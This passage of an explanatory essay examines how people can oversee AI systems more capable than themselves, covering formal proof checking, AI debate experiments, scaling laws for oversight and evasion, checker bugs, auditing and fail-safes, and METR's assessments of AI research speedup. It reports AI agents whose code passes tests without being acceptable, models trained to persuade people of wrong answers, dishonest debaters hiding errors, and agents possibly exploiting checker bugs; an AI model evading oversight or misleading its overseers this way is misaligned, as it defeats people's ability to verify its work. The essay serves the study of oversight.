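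Statements can also be too long to check at a glance. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reported not yet having heard of anybody who had carefully checked them all. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

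The Riemann case was easier because Mathlib already contained the statement. Building Mathlib took a great deal of human work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the library at 2.5 million lines, with more than 700 contributors. Writing a proof in checkable form was also slow before AI. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. As this kind of work takes less labour, overseers can reasonably demand evidence that would once have taken too much labour to produce.

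People have been slower to understand the proof than to become certain that it is correct. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to it with help from three AI systems. He explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Three days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of the Lean proof, about 76,000 lines long, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. So in the days after the announcement, people knew that the hypothesis was true even though nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. They did not have to keep pace with the machine to decide whether to believe the theorem.

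They had certified only one sentence, though, not the conduct of the system that proved it. Code containing a valid proof could still do something harmful when someone runs it, so the final checks used an inert export of the proof. Xena describes taking a similar precaution by running the code for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer.

### Work that no proof checker can judge

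Most work has no agreed definition of success that a program could check it against. Software comes closest, since programmers can write tests. But when the evaluation organisation METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real programming tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and a team can learn little from them about whether it will be able to maintain the code. Current agents are much better, but their code can still pass the tests without being acceptable. A formal proof can guarantee more than tests can, but only if somebody has written down exactly what the program should do, and nobody has done that for a large commercial system.

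Research judgment is harder still. A laboratory that follows an AI's advice to drop one project for another learns how the new project turned out, but not what the dropped one would have produced. A government may try a strategy once and learn the result ten years later, when much else has changed. In such cases the AI may have no short piece of evidence to give.

A check can also look objective and fail. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. Hospitals eventually find out which patients had sepsis,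 but an equally misleading test of a ten-year strategy could go undetected.

### Judging with help from AI

If people can't judge a piece of work alone, another AI system might help them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the debate should narrow to a point small enough for the judge to settle. The paper showed that, in theory, if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who could settle only NP problems directly could settle a much larger class by watching a debate. That class includes questions about who wins certain long games.

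Researchers have tested the idea with debates in which the debaters can read a long story, but the judge has to answer questions about it from their arguments and a few quotations. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, with people as debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

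Both teams also looked at how judges' accuracy changed as the debaters improved, which matters more if the gap between overseers and AI systems is widening. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Michael and colleagues saw signs of the same effect, and also signs that judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more skilled. If this holds for much stronger systems, an overseer should prefer hearing two capable systems debate to relying on the advice of one.

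Debate does not always help. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people one short written argument for each answer, and the arguments did not help. In a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, weaker AI models acted as the judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the debaters were only more capable than the judge, which is closer to the situation of a person overseeing a superior machine. In a 2025 experiment, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge contested claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. People again judged more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one, by up to about ten percentage points.

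In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50 per cent more flaws in a summary if they saw a model's criticisms of it. The same year, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than they or the chatbot did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' review did not find such synergy on average, and the people and the chatbot in Bowman's study were much closer in ability than they would be today.

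Training that makes a model helpful can also make it misleading. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that people with limited time accepted models' wrong answers more often after the models were trained on human approval, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The models had become more convincing but no better at the tasks. In a debate, an opponent might expose such an answer, but Beth Barnes and Christiano warned in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that even an honest opponent could not locate the mistake. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules that provably avoid this problem under certain assumptions, though it is not yet clear how well those assumptions fit real disputes.

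Mathematicians now use AI where the final verdict does not depend on it. Rubinstein ran his checks of the Riemann proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Proof checkers, not the agent, determined whether the proof was valid, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the process.

### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled oversight as a game in which one player tries to catch or defeat a stronger one. They gave each language model a general Elo rating and two more for each game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. The overseer's chance of success follows from the difference between its oversight rating and its opponent's evasion rating, by the same formula as in chess.

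They found that skill at overseeing and skill at evading both depend on general ability in a similar way. Below some level of ability, a model is too weak to play properly, and gains that leave it below that level make no difference. Above that level, its rating rises roughly in a straight line with ability, then levels off once the task is so easy that more ability doesn't help.

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which can then check an even stronger one. The table gives their estimates of how often this would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer.

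| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players have to find a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score 9 per cent. In three of the four games, overseers facing the same gap did little better. The games tested language models, and the stronger player was always trying to win, so the results don't measure how people would do with proof checkers, unlimited time or a cooperative system.

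The formula clarifies what it means for checking to be easier than doing. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the overseer's task is easier by the equivalent of 600 Elo points, and that both players' skills rise in step with general ability.

| Capability gap in Elo points | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 400 | 76% |
| 800 | 24% |
| 1,200 | 3% |

On these assumptions, an easier task delays the failure of oversight but does not prevent it. The exception is a task where more ability stops helping beyond some level. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a brilliant player cannot beat a competent one. Similarly, a proof checker with a correct kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement, however ingenious the dishonest prover is. So people could oversee a far stronger system without keeping pace with it if they could turn enough of its work into tasks of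 this kind.

### Who checks the checker?

The kernel also has to be correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this became urgent during 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding bugs and people discovered a burst of them in the Lean kernel and other checkers. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent try this unless told to.

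In late July he asked Claude to modify an existing checker so that it would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. The result was too slow, so he abandoned it. He later produced con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. People used it to check the Riemann proof that November. Trust in the theorem now depends partly on trust in con-leche, which depends on the checker's own proof, the axioms of set theory, and the computers that ran it.

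This chain of trust does not end in certainty, but each link is smaller and simpler than the proof it supports, and many people can examine it. Using several checkers also helps. If five checkers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that all five would accept it would be one in ten billion. But if there were a one in a thousand chance that a shared flaw would make them all accept it, the risk would be at least one in a thousand. On the Royal Majesty, two displays agreed because both relied on the same GPS receiver. The formal proof behind con-leche is valuable partly because it addresses possible flaws in Lean's logic, which might affect every checker.

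Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is true of the proof's steps, but people also had to make sure that the statement being proved was the right one.

When one language model checks another, the chain of checks is much weaker. The checker is about as complicated as the system it checks, and it may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. They might also share goals that their developers did not intend. People can measure the checker's reliability only on cases where they know the right answer by some other means, and those tend to be the easier ones. An AI checker can still read every line, and it won't lose concentration after half an hour. But if people hand it the work, they have to oversee the checker instead.

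### Auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and limited access

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on methods that engineers already use to control complicated systems than review every decision. None of these methods requires a person to outperform the machine.

An auditor examines a sample of the work afterwards. Suppose an AI system does something forbidden in a share p of its tasks, and an auditor who looks at such a task recognises the problem with probability q. After n randomly chosen tasks, the chance of having caught at least one violation is

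1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

If the system misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, an auditor who recognises every violation must check about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. An auditor who recognises only a fifth of them must check about 15,000. A weak auditor can therefore make up for lack of skill by checking more tasks, which a pilot in an emergency cannot do. Checking more tasks does not help if the auditor recognises no violations, or if the system behaves well until a single disastrous act.

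Monitoring means watching a system continuously, usually with software that alerts a person when it detects something unusual. It can be fast enough to stop an action in progress, but the person who receives the alert still has to decide whether it matters.

A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when certain limits are crossed. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A circuit breaker works even if no one knows why prices are falling. But a fail-safe requires a safe state, and a system running a hospital's intensive care unit may not have one.

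Limiting access requires the least from the overseer. An AI system that has no way to send money can't be talked into sending it, whatever its reasoning. But people use AI agents to do things, and each restriction makes the agents less useful. Someone also has to foresee which permissions are dangerous in combination.

These methods greatly reduce how often human judgment is needed, but somebody still has to set the limits, choose what to monitor and understand the reports. If the only people who can interpret an audit are using an AI to explain it, somebody has to check that AI too.

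Companies write risk reports on their own AI systems, but outsiders can judge the arguments in them without being able to build such systems. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (May 2026), METR found that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

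METR did not need to match Claude at research to find a weak argument. But it depended on Anthropic for access, and the evidence was hard to interpret even with that access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts can't check the conclusions.

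### How fast overseers have to work

That assessment also gives the best estimate of how quickly the systems are changing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), different ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on strategy or research judgment could be slower.

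METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold to have this effect, though the figure is very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. The speedup would have to be much more than twofold because better algorithms account for only part of progress, and researchers' labour is only one of the things needed to find them. The number of human researchers is growing at about the old rate. If this is right, the amount of AI-assisted work is rising quickly relative to the number of people who could understand it.

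Human institutions have usually taken much longer than this to adjust. American airlines, for example, had more than five years to comply with the 2013 rule on training in manual flying. If AI progresses at twice its old pace, it would make almost eleven years' worth of progress at the old rate before a rule that slow took effect. METR's own assessment took 11 weeks, or about five months of progress at the old rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the measurements are also getting less reliable.

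Overseers can also speed up. Breitner went from a first experiment to a working verified checker in less than four months, with AI helping at the start. Volunteers certified the Riemann proof in only a day. Both succeeded in a field where people had already agreed on exactly what they were checking.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the pace of AI research is the wrong measure. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, and that this happens slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 applications in which organisations predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and most used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals and airlines may therefore have years after a system becomes technically possible to learn how to oversee it.

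This reply is much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research before releasing it, without needing a regulator's approval or having to persuade customers. The people overseeing that research have to judge the newest systems first, often without a proof checker, while those systems help build the next ones.
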